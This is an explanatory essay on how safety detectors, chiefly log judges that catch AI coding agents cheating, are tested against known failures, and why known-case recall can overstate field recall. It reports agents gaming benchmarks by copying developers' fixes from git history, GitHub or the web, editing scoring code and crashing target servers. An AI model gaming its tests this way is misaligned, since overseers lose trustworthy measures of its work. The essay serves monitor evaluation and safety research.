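# Validating Safety Detectors Against Known Failures, and the Limits of Benchmark Recall

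## Detectors, known failures and the scores used to grade them

A safety detector is any tool, model or procedure that flags unsafe behaviour, such as an AI agent cheating on its task or a simulated car heading for a collision. Makers of detectors often test them on failures that people have already found. Suppose a tool looks for cheating in the logs of AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run code by themselves to finish a task. Its makers test it on ten logs in which someone has confirmed that the agent cheated, and it flags nine of them.

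The result is evidence that the tool recognises the kind of cheating in those ten logs, but the evidence is weak, because a score of nine out of ten has a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to above 99%. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that a usable estimate requires about 100 confirmed violations. If one log in ten contains a violation, finding that many means reading around 1,000 logs.

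The tool may have caught the nine because its instructions list the tricks those agents used. Its success therefore does not show whether it would also flag a way of cheating that nobody has described, and testing it on more logs of the familiar kind would not show this either. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes how a model can miss cheating it has not been told to look for. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, an agent looking up the finished answer in a software project's stored history. The model described the command as "a routine investigation step". It classed the behaviour as a problem only after the researchers supplied the issue report, which in effect told it what to look for.

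### The detectors and their known cases

The tool in the example is a log judge, usually a language model instructed to read the record of an agent's run and decide whether the agent cheated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, built one to search its old test logs. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewing model receives the log, information about the intended solution, and a rubric that lists the known cheating risks for the benchmark (the fixed set of test tasks) and a general "other" category. Three models review each log, and each rates its confidence in anything it flags from 1 to 10.

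Lie detectors look for statements that a language model makes while believing them false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts this definition of a lie. Some detectors read the model's written reasoning. Others, called probes, are small classifiers that work on the model's internal activations. A third kind is a classifier that uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked follow-up questions.

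Program analysers, which are much older, examine source code for bugs, often without running it. Collision searches test a simulated car. They vary the scene, for instance where a pedestrian steps out or how hard the vehicle in front brakes, and rerun the simulation until the car hits something. Because the search generates its own cases, a test on known failures counts how many known collisions the search reaches within a given number of runs.

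Known cases are violations that people reported and confirmed before the test. Those for cars come from crash and incident reports, while those for software come largely from bug trackers. Researchers have gathered the software cases into collections, and *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) lists BugBench and Defects4J among those that draw on real programs. Cheating by agents has a shorter record, much of it from earlier audits. CAISI's *Background* credits the evaluation group METR with observing agents that modified the code scoring them, and the company Scale AI with catching models that searched online for benchmark answers. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, found agents reading a project's later changes in its stored history. All of these are failures that someone noticed, and unnoticed failures may differ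 from them.

### One table and the scores it gives

All the basic scores come from sorting cases by whether the detector flagged them and whether they are violations. The table below shows this for an invented detector and 100,000 logs, 100 of which contain cheating.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,911 |
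| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Some authors call it sensitivity or the true positive rate, and others report its complement, the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

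The test on ten confirmed logs fills in only the "Violation" column, so a tool that flagged every log would score ten out of ten. To measure the false positive rate, the makers also have to run the tool on logs they know to be harmless.

An oracle, which can be a rule, a measurement or a person, decides whether each case counts as a failure. A collision in a simulator is fairly easy to measure. Lies are harder to identify. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex, without any belief. In either case, a detector that doesn't flag the claim as a lie is correct. Human labels also contain errors, and Mohl and colleagues warn that their own graders may have overlooked violations in long logs.

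In real use, reviewers check the flagged cases, so they can calculate precision. But they seldom read the 98,911 logs that the detector did not flag, so they do not know whether those logs contain ten violations or a thousand. We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of recall. Known-case recall is the share of known cases that the detector flags. Field recall is the share of all violations in real use that it flags, including those nobody has reported. A test on known failures measures known-case recall, which indicates field recall only if the known cases resemble the other violations.

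### When violations are rare

A precision of 8% surprises most people who have just read "90% recall, 1% false positives". The cause is the base rate, the share of cases that are violations, which in the table is one in 1,000. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms because harmless logs outnumber violations by 999 to one. At that ratio, a small error rate on harmless logs produces far more flags than a high detection rate on violations.

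Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that computer break-ins are so rare that even a low false positive rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. He assumed a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms well before the rate got that high.

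Rarity also raises the share of unflagged logs that are harmless, whether or not the detector works. In the table, that share is 99.99%, but it would still be 99.9% if the tool flagged nothing.

Measured base rates for agent cheating vary widely, and a detector's precision varies with them. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give lower bounds from CAISI's logs. Agents solved tasks by looking up newer code in 0.1% of logs on SWE-bench Verified, and by crashing the target server in 4.8% of logs on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of software attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 8% at the 0.1% rate and 82% at the 4.8% rate. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit at the coding-tool company Cursor in which an automated auditor judged that the model had copied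 the fix from the web in 57% of 731 runs. The same detector's precision would be about 99% at that rate, although the 57% figure itself comes from an automated detector.

The way a test set is built can hide the problem. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless answer to the same request. The pairing makes it easy to measure recall and the false positive rate, and the paper reports those two rates. On such a set, the detector in the table would have a precision of 99%.

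### Thresholds and AUROC

Many detectors produce a score and flag a case when the score reaches a chosen value, called the decision threshold. CAISI, for example, reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. The wording of a prompt can also set the threshold. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which tests whether coding agents exploit the tests that grade them, the log judge is instructed to answer "cheating" if it is not sure. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate.

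Small mistakes in setting the threshold can matter as much as the detector's design. Cooney and colleagues re-ran an earlier lie detector whose makers had reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that calibrated the threshold, and recall fell to 73.2% after they corrected it.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that the detector scores a random violation above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a set of lie-detecting probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data and 0.67 on other types.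 An AUROC of 0.67 means the probes score the harmless case above the lie in about one pair in three.

AUROC does not change with the base rate, because each axis of the curve uses only one column of the table. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* presents this as an advantage. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, object that ROC plots can mislead readers about reliability when harmless cases far outnumber violations. Both points hold, because ignoring the base rate allows fair comparison between datasets with different base rates but also leaves out how much work false alarms will create. If 1% of harmless logs score above every violation and the rest score below every violation, AUROC is 0.99. But a reviewer who reads the 100,000 logs in the earlier example from the highest score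 down will read 999 harmless ones before reaching the first case of cheating.

### Three grades of novelty

Recall and AUROC don't measure how new a failure is, so a study that reports "new" violations also has to specify how new they are. Copying answers from a project's history provides an example of each degree of newness. Software teams commonly use git, a program that stores every past version of their code. SWE-bench gives an agent a real project as it stood before the developers fixed a bug. In some copies of the benchmark, the stored history also included later versions, so an agent could type `git log`, find the developers' fix and submit it as its own work.

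A new instance is a known failure in a new place. For example, Zhong and colleagues found agents doing the same thing in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. Nobody had reported the flaw there, but someone who knew about the flaw in SWE-bench could have looked for it.

A new variant is a known failure in altered form. For example, an agent can obtain the developers' fix without opening the local history. CAISI found OpenAI's o3 model doing this by fetching the current code from GitHub, or by installing the latest release of the package and reading its source. A rule that searches logs for `git log` would miss both methods.

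A new type of failure is one that nobody has described before. Copying from history was a new type until someone first reported it. A team whose rubric listed only edited tests and hard-coded outputs would have had to classify it as "other".

Whether a failure counts as a new type or a variant of a known one depends on how finely people sort failures. CAISI groups git history, newer code on GitHub and online walkthroughs as "solution contamination", while Jain counts web lookup and history mining as two patterns. A claim of novelty therefore needs a date and a list of earlier reports to compare against. Without them, the finding may be a rediscovery, meaning a known case found again without being told where or what it is. Rediscovery is still a useful test of a search method, and Zhong and colleagues used it deliberately to recover the SWE-bench exploit under blind conditions.

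### Four claims about a detector

Known-case recall can appear in support of four different claims, and discussions of detectors often run them together.

The most modest claim is that the detector still catches old failures. A developer who rewrites a log judge's prompt, or replaces the model behind it, can rerun the ten logs and check whether the judge catches fewer than nine. Known cases work well for this because a drop means something has broken.

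A developer may also claim that one detector beats another. Testing that claim requires running both on the same cases, but knowing the total number of violations in the world matters less. Kashyap and colleagues consider it hard, if not impossible, to list every bug in a non-trivial program, but they still find recall on known bugs useful for comparing tools. In *Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents on impossible tasks, a language-model judge caught all 55 confirmed cheats, while rules that used only the host machine's record caught 27. A different mix of cheats could narrow or reverse this gap.

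One example is enough to show that a detector can find something new, provided that an oracle confirms the violation and nobody had reported it. A detector can meet this standard and still miss many violations. Mohl and colleagues' log scanners found cases in the benchmark CORE-Bench where agents could reach the answers directly, a weakness that they believe nobody had reported. Across their test benchmarks, the two models they used as scanners caught 70% and 42% of the violations of this kind that human graders identified.

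The strongest claim, that the detector finds most of the violations that occur in the field, is about field recall. Anyone who treats an absence of alerts as a sign of safety relies on this claim. Supporting it requires an estimate of the violations that the detector missed and nobody reported, which a list of known cases does not contain. Researchers have tried to get closer to supporting it by planting failures on purpose, withholding whole types of failure from a detector's design and training, searching for new violations, and auditing detectors already in use. Each of these methods, like the replay of known cases, should be judged by which of the four claims its results support.

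## What recall on known failures implies about the failures nobody has found

Suppose 1,000 of a company's agent logs contain cheating. Reviewers have found and confirmed 50 of these cases, and a detector flags 45 of the 50, so its known-case recall is 90%. The test did not include the other 950 cases, and the detector might flag all of them or none. Its field recall could therefore be anywhere from 4.5% (45 of 1,000) to 99.5% (995 of 1,000).

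In general, if people know of a share *d* of all violations and the detector flags a share *r* of those, then

*d* × *r* ≤ field recall ≤ *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*).

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *d*, so a better score on the known cases does not narrow it. A detector that flagged all 50 would have a field recall between 5% and 100%. If reviewers had found 500 of the 1,000 cases and the detector flagged 450 of those, the range would be 45% to 95%. In practice developers cannot calculate the bounds, because *d* depends on the total number of violations, which they do not know. To narrow the range, they have to look for unreported violations, for instance by reading a random sample of unflagged logs, or assume something about how those violations relate to the known ones.

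### Known-case recall as a capture-recapture estimate

Biologists have a method for counting animals that they cannot all see. They catch some, mark them and release them. Later they make a second catch and count the marked animals in it. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, they conclude that they marked about a quarter of the population the first time. With *n*₁ animals in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both,

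estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture-recapture. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces it to Petersen (1896), who assumed that the two catches are independent.

Any two lists drawn from the same population can replace the two catches. Epidemiologists took up the method largely because they did not know what share of cases their surveillance systems detected, according to *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*. To estimate this share in *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013*, for example, researchers divided the number of reported infections by a capture-recapture estimate of the total. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Basin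 (1973) with applying the method to software by treating the bugs one tester found as the marked animals and the bugs a second tester found as the second catch.

A test on known failures has the same structure, with the known cases as the marked animals and the real violations that the detector flags as the second catch. Suppose the detector in the opening example flags 180 real violations across all the company's logs, including 45 of the 50 known ones. The estimated total is 50 × 180 / 45 = 200 violations, so the detector's estimated field recall is 180 out of 200, or 90%, the same as its known-case recall. This estimate always equals known-case recall, because dividing *n*₂ by the estimated total gives *m* / *n*₁, the share of known cases that the detector flags.

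Anyone who treats known-case recall as field recall is therefore making a capture-recapture estimate, even if they never calculate a total. In the example, that estimate is badly wrong, because the detector flags only 180 of the company's 1,000 cases of cheating, a field recall of 18%.

According to Briand and colleagues, the formula assumes that no animals enter or leave the population between the catches. This holds for a detector that runs on the same logs the reviewers searched, but not if the known cases come from older agents that cheated in other ways. The formula also assumes that all animals are equally easy to catch, and Briand and colleagues think this assumption needs the most attention.

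### The independence condition

For a violation drawn at random from all those that exist, let *D* be the event that someone has reported it and *T* the event that the detector flags it. Field recall is P(*T*), and known-case recall is P(*T* | *D*), the chance that the detector flags a violation given that someone has reported it.

The covariance of the two events measures how much more often they happen together than they would by chance:

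Cov(*T*, *D*) = P(*T* and *D*) − P(*T*) × P(*D*).

Moving the product to the other side and dividing by P(*D*) gives

P(*T* | *D*) = P(*T*) + Cov(*T*, *D*) / P(*D*).

Known-case recall thus equals field recall plus an error term, which is zero only if the detector's finds are independent of the original discoverer's. If people know about only a small share of violations, P(*D*), even a small covariance between the two sets of finds can produce a large error.

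Independence can fail even if the detector's developers have never heard of the known cases. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) explain why in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Suppose two procedures work separately, so that for any particular fault, whether one finds it has no effect on whether the other does. If the first misses a fault, the fault is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to miss it too. They prove that the two procedures miss the same faults more often than independence would imply if, and only if, faults that are harder for one tend to be harder for the other, meaning that the two difficulties have a positive covariance. When someone applies the same procedure twice, this covariance is the variance in difficulty between faults, which is positive unless all faults are equally hard.

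Littlewood and colleagues report an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students checked the code by reading it, and 36 tested how the program behaved. On the first program, a checker found 59% of the faults on average, but the miss rates for each fault imply that a second checker would find 70% of the faults that the first had found. Measuring the second checker's recall on only those faults would therefore overstate it by 11 percentage points, even if the two never communicated. Testers did about equally well on the faults that checkers found (53.5%) and on all faults (52.8%), so the two methods were close to independent on that program.

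Contact between the discoverer and the detector's developers adds to the covariance. Alpizar-Jara et al., in *Captura-recaptura em software inspecções*, give the example of reviewers who learn of a fault after a colleague detects it. In France, the hospital practitioners who code a diagnosis often also notify the other registers, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* advises readers to suspect positive dependence, which makes the estimated total too low. A developer who writes a log judge's rubric after reading published accounts of cheating creates the same dependence between the detector and the known cases.

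### An example with easy and hard violations

Suppose there are 1,000 violations, of which 100 are easy to spot and 900 are hard. The original discoverer finds 80% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones. The detector finds 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Within each group, the two find violations independently. The table gives average counts, so one of them is a fraction.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
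|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Discoverer finds | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Detector finds | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Both find | 72 | 0.9 | 72.9 |
| Known-case recall | 90% | 5% | 74.4% |
| Field recall | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |

The detector flags 72.9 of the 98 known cases, a known-case recall of about 74%, and 135 of all 1,000 violations, a field recall of 13.5%. The covariance formula gives the difference. P(*T* and *D*) is 0.0729, but it would be 0.135 × 0.098 = 0.0132 if *T* and *D* were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.0597, and dividing it by 0.098 gives an error of 61 percentage points.

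The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 98 × 135 / 72.9, or about 180 violations, while the true total is 1,000. The discoverer and the detector together find about 160, so the estimate implies that roughly 20 remain, when 840 do.

The detector performs exactly as well on the known cases in each group as it does on the rest of that group. The error arises because easy violations are 10% of all violations but 82% of the known cases. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) describes this bias in general terms. Animals appear in a sample in proportion to how easy they are to catch, so the sample overrepresents the easy ones.

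El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the same error by simulation. They simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects for each of 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector skill. When each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each defect, the median Lincoln-Petersen estimate was 3% too low. When 20 of the 30 defects were hard, and each inspector had an 8% chance of finding each hard one, the median estimate was about 13 defects, or 57% too low. The middle half of those estimates spanned only 13 percentage points, so a team that repeated such an inspection would usually get a similar underestimate.

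Real inspections show a similar tendency. Briand and colleagues used records of NASA professionals reading requirements documents that contained 15 to 29 defects known to the experimenters. Estimates of the number of defects were generally too low, and none of the methods they tried was accurate enough to recommend with fewer than four readers. Testing one detector against one list of known cases corresponds to an inspection with two readers.

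### Whether the data can reveal the error

Sorting the violations by difficulty would fix the example in principle. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives 80 × 90 / 72 = 100 easy violations and 18 × 45 / 0.9 = 900 hard ones, both correct. But 0.9 is the expected overlap, and a real overlap is a whole number. About four times in ten, the discoverer and the detector would have no hard violation in common, and the formula would require dividing by zero. With one in common the estimate would be 810, and with two it would be 405. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation, when all 30 defects were hard, the two inspectors usually found no defects in common, and the formula failed in 808 of 1,000 inspections.

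Without such sorting, the counts themselves contain no warning. Rounded to whole numbers, the example produces 73 violations that both find, 25 that only the discoverer finds and 62 that only the detector finds. The number that neither finds is unknown. Statisticians measure dependence between two lists with the odds ratio:

(both × neither) / (only discoverer × only detector).

Independence means a ratio of 1, which implies about 21 violations that neither found, while a ratio of 39 implies about 840. The three observed counts are the same either way, so they cannot show which ratio is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) proves more generally that, for any number of lists, assuming a value for the dependence that involves all of them at once places no restriction on the observed data. A third list lets researchers check the dependence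 between the other two, but only if they assume something about how all three interact.

A developer can still report how the estimate varies with the assumption. If the odds ratio in the example could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10, the number of violations that neither found is between about 21 and 214. That range still excludes the true figure of 840, so the method relies on a realistic view of how strong the dependence might be.

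### Chao's lower bound

Repeated searches allow a weaker but safer conclusion. In 1987, Anne Chao showed how to estimate a minimum for the number of animals that nobody has caught, even when some are much harder to catch than others. Chao and Colwell (2017) explain the reasoning for species in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, and the same reasoning applies to violations. Suppose *k* similarly skilled reviewers search the same logs independently. Let *Q*₁ be the number of violations that exactly one reviewer finds and *Q*₂ the number that exactly two find.

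One more reviewer would be expected to find about *Q*₁ / *k* violations that nobody had found before. The violations that only one reviewer found have an average chance of detection of about 2*Q*₂ / ((*k* − 1) × *Q*₁) in any one search. Violations that everyone missed should be no easier to find than that, so there must be enough of them to supply the expected new finds at that chance or a lower one. Dividing the expected new finds by the chance of detection gives the bound:

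number missed by everyone ≥ ((*k* − 1) / *k*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂).

The same inequality follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The estimate is close to the true number, and not just a minimum, if the violations that everyone missed are about as hard to find as those that exactly one reviewer found. Differences among the easy violations do not matter because, as Chao and Colwell point out, frequently found items carry almost no information about missing ones.

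In the example, the bound is a large improvement. Suppose five reviewers, each with the original discoverer's abilities, search for the 1,000 violations. On average they find 186 in total, with 83.7 found by exactly one reviewer and 8.5 by exactly two. The bound on the number that all five missed is then about 330. This is less than half the true number, about 814, but it shows that most violations remain undiscovered.

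The bound leaves out violations that no reviewer can recognise, since these add to neither count. If reviewers share notes, the bound comes out too low, because some violations that one reviewer would have found alone are counted as found by two. Merging duplicate reports in a list of known cases discards the counts that the formula requires.

### How the mix of types changes recall

Violations can be divided into types in ways other than easy and hard. For any division, overall recall is the average of the detector's recall on each type, weighted by how common the type is. Overall recall can therefore change when the mix of types changes, even if recall on each type stays the same.

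A comparison between two detectors can reverse when the mix of violations differs from the mix in the test, as figures from the railway experiment show. A quarter of the faults in that experiment involved a rule for labelling a train's route across sections of track. Testers found 71% of these faults and 45% of the others, while checkers found 30% and 67%. Overall, checkers found 57% of the faults and testers found 52%. In a program where three quarters of the faults involved the labelling rule, the same rates would mean that testers found 64% and checkers 39%.

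The source of the known cases has a similar effect. Kashyap and colleagues planted bugs in grep, a text-search program, and ran the Clang Static Analyzer on them. In its faster mode, the analyser found 88% of the bugs modelled on examples from its own documentation and tests, but 36% of those modelled on examples from Infer, a rival tool. Infer had no consistent advantage on its own examples. In grep, it found 50% of the bugs modelled on its own examples and 45% of those modelled on Clang's. In the web server nginx, it found 18% and 52% respectively. The source of the examples changed the scores by 5 to 52 percentage points, in directions that would have been hard to predict.

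If developers know how common each type of failure is in real use, they can reweight recall to correct for the benchmark's mix. Kashyap and colleagues note that these frequencies are hard to determine for software bugs. For a type that nobody has described, developers have neither a frequency nor a recall figure, so reweighting leaves it out.

### How many known cases a test needs

Suppose for the moment that the known cases are a random sample of all violations. A perfect score would still leave uncertainty, and the amount depends on the number of cases. A detector with true recall *p* has a chance of *p*ⁿ of finding all *n* independent cases. The lower 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

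lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*).

Finding three out of three cases gives a lower bound of 37% on recall, so a detector that misses most violations could still find all three by luck. Finding ten out of ten gives a lower bound of 74%. To support a claim of 95% recall, a detector has to find 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if it misses one. A claim of 99% recall requires 299 out of 299.

This calculation covers only chance variation. In the easy-and-hard example, adding known cases from the same kind of discoverer would bring measured recall closer to 74%, while field recall stayed at 13.5%. The interval around measured recall would shrink until it excluded the field value.

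The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which is not true of many lists. Suppose a list of 60 reports contains ten reports of each of six exploits. The detector may flag all ten reports of an exploit or none of them, depending on whether it recognises the exploit. The list then contains only six independent cases, so finding all 60 reports gives a lower bound of 61% on the share of exploits the detector recognises, rather than the 95% that 60 independent cases would give.

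Most lists fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with an effective sample size,

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*c* − 1) × ρ),

where *c* is the number of reports per exploit and ρ is the correlation between results on reports of the same exploit. When ρ is 1, the 60 reports count as six cases. When it is 0.5, they count as about 11.

How to count known failures depends on the question. The audit at Cursor found more than 400 examples of a model apparently copying a fix from the web. These examples can show how reliably a judge recognises web copying in further runs, but they count as roughly one case when estimating how many different ways of cheating the judge would recognise.

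Briand and colleagues were similarly cautious with their own data. They combined the NASA readers in groups of three to create about 200 "virtual inspections" from eight documents. Because groups that share readers give similar results, they used eight as the sample size in their significance tests, not 200.

### The argument from known failures to unknown ones

People who present a high known-case recall as evidence of safety rarely spell out the reasoning. A complete version would run as follows:

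1. The detector flags a large share of the known cases.
2. There are enough independent known cases to make luck an unlikely explanation.
3. The developers did not use those cases, or accounts of them, to build or adjust the detector.
4. The unreported violations are about as easy for the detector to recognise as the reported ones.
5. Therefore the detector flags a similarly large share of the unreported violations.

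Developers can establish the first premise by measurement and the second by counting distinct exploits. To establish the third, they need records of how they built the detector. If the detector is a language model, they also need to know whether its training data included published accounts of the exploits.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which restates the independence condition in ordinary language. This premise can be false even when the third is true. In the railway experiment, the second checker did not know which faults the first had found, yet still did better on those faults than on the faults as a whole. The fourth premise is also doubtful more generally, because whatever made a violation noticeable to a person, such as an obvious command in a log, may make it noticeable to the detector too.

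A defender of the argument can reply that known and unknown violations often share a mechanism. For example, some agents submit the developers' own bug fix as their work. A detector that compares each submission with the published fix looks for copied text, regardless of whether the agent found it in the stored history, on GitHub or in a newer release of the package. Even if reviewers have so far reported only copying from the stored history, the detector's success on those cases is still good evidence about how it would perform on the other two.

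This reply has a statistical counterpart in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, which replaces Petersen's assumption of overall independence with independence among cases that share the same measured characteristics. In the easy-and-hard table, known-case recall was accurate within each column, so if all violations with the same mechanism belong in one column, it does not matter which of them people happened to report.

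It is hard to show that known and undiscovered failures belong in the same group. The Clang Static Analyzer detects a null pointer in a memory-copy call when the bug is in its own short test program. When Kashyap and colleagues planted the same kind of bug in grep, where it depended on events elsewhere in the program, the analyser missed it. The railway data also show how much variation a sensible grouping can hide. Treating all faults within each of the two types as equally hard to detect gives an estimate that two checkers would both miss 20.7% of faults, but using the rates for individual faults raises the estimate to 24.4%.

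The reply therefore works best when developers can explain which feature the detector responds to and why every violation with that mechanism must have it. It then supports conclusions about new instances and about variants that keep the feature, but not about types of violation that lack it. For example, an agent that rewrites the tests used to grade it may submit no copied text for a detector to find.

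### Estimates that are too low, and the value of a miss

Known-case recall can also understate field recall. This happens when the discoverer is good at finding what the detector tends to miss, and the reverse, so that the covariance is negative. It happened on the second railway program, where faults that were hard for checkers were often easy for testers. The published miss rates imply that testers would find 44% of the faults that a checker had found, but they found 51% of all the faults. Lincoln-Petersen would put the total at about 9.2 faults, when there were eight.

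Detectors can end up in the same position. Suppose an existing filter blocks the obvious violations before anyone examines them, so reviewers report only what gets past it. A new detector that resembles the filter will do poorly on the reported cases, although it may catch most of the violations that agents attempt. Whether known-case recall is too low or too high depends on how the known cases were found. It is more likely to be too high where developers studied earlier reports, or where reviewers and the detector look for the same obvious signs.

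In that more common situation, a low score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one, because field recall can be no higher than known-case recall if the covariance is zero or positive. A detector that truly catches only 40% of violations like the known ones catches at most 40% of all violations. One that truly catches 95% of violations like the known ones could catch anywhere from 95% of all violations down to *d* × *r*, the guaranteed minimum from the start of this section, which may be close to zero.

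A miss can also distinguish good detectors from poor ones better than a hit does. If a good detector flags 90% of all violations and a poor one flags 40%, a hit is 2.25 times as likely from the good detector, and a miss is six times as likely from the poor one. But a detector that recognises only published exploits might flag 95% of known cases and 5% of unreported ones. It would have a 60% chance of scoring ten out of ten on known cases, compared with 35% for the good detector. A perfect score would therefore be slight evidence for this detector over the good one, even though it would miss nearly all unreported violations.

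When a detector misses a known failure, developers can examine the case to find out what the detector overlooked. Once they have changed the detector to catch that case, a later hit confirms that the repair still works, but the case is no longer an independent test of whether the detector recognises violations its developers have not seen.

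## Replaying failures that were already reported

A replay test restores a system to its state before anyone reported a known failure, then runs a detector to see whether it would have caught the problem. In *To what extent could we detect field defects?*, Thung, Lucia and colleagues (2014) replayed 200 bugs from three Java programs to find out whether five static analysers, which examine code without running it, would have flagged the bugs before users ran into them.

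### How researchers set up a replay

Thung and colleagues started from bug reports that developers had already resolved, since a fix confirms that the bug was real and shows roughly where it was. For each report, they downloaded the code as it stood just before the fix and identified the faulty lines by hand. This was easy for one bug in the search library Lucene, because the fix changed `==` to `!=` on a single line. Other fixes also added new code or tidied the layout, so the changed lines did not match the faulty ones. They then ran the analysers on the old code and compared the warnings with the faulty lines.

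They kept only the bugs whose faulty lines they could identify unambiguously. Most replays lose some cases in a similar way, and the lost cases may not be typical. A bug that people struggle to trace to particular lines may also be hard for an analyser to recognise, and if so, leaving it out raises the measured recall.

Other detectors need different preparation. An agent's log does not change, so researchers can give it to a log judge as is, but they have to remove from the judge's instructions anything people learned from the failure. For a simulated car, they have to rebuild the scene from a crash report. Restoring the old code cannot remove the original report from a language model's training data.

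A replay also needs harmless cases. For software, the fixed version of the faulty code is a hard test because the two differ by only a few lines, and a detector that flags both has probably not recognised the bug. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that scores how likely a function is to contain a memory error. Its AUROC was 0.73 when it compared vulnerable functions with harmless ones, but only 0.56, barely above chance, when it compared each vulnerable function with its own fix.

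### Matching a warning to a bug

An analyser that warns about the wrong comparison in the Lucene line has found the bug. But CheckStyle, one of the tools in the study, mainly enforces coding standards and might flag the same line for its spacing. A rule that counts any warning on a faulty line as a detection would count both, although the spacing warning would not help anyone find the bug.

Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, separated these two outcomes. They ran three static analysers on 594 bugs from 15 Java projects, using an extended version of the Defects4J collection. They compared warnings with bugs automatically to find possible detections, then checked each one by hand to see whether the warning concerned the bug. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the final detection rate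 as 4.5%, or about 27 of the 594 bugs.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner measured how much the choice of scoring rule matters. They ran six analysers, one of them commercial, on 27 C and C++ programs containing 192 vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue. Because many CVE reports name only the affected function, they matched warnings to functions instead of lines. They scored the same warnings under four rules.

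| What counts as finding a vulnerability | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| A warning of any kind in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| A warning of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| A warning of any kind in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| A warning of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

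The same commercial tool had the highest recall under all four matching rules, but its recall ranged from 20% to 53% depending only on how a match was defined. The range of 47% to 80% in the paper's summary is this tool's miss rate, and the other five tools missed more.

The loosest rule also rewards luck, since a tool that flagged 15% of all functions at random would find about 15% of the vulnerabilities that affect a single function. The strictest rule can undercount useful warnings, because a developer who reads a correct warning in one affected function may well find the others without help. Researchers have not settled on a standard. *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors* tested five analysers on 102 null-pointer bugs, using two existing matching methods and two new ones.

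Language models make matching harder because they answer in prose. The experiments behind Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) scored answers by looking for the components of a correct explanation. One answer from DeepSeek R1 mentioned every component and received the top score, although it concluded that the code was safe.

### How many past bugs static analysers find

The 4.5% for Java analysers and the 53% for C analysers are not directly comparable, because the studies counted matches differently and used different kinds of bugs. Habib and Pradel required a person to confirm each match, while the 53% comes from the loosest of four matching rules. Lipp and colleagues replayed security vulnerabilities, 117 of which involved mishandling memory and similar resources, which all six of their tools have rules for. Defects4J contains ordinary bugs. According to Cui and colleagues, studies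 of this sort find that analysers miss most bugs because no rule covers them or because they depend on what the application is meant to do.

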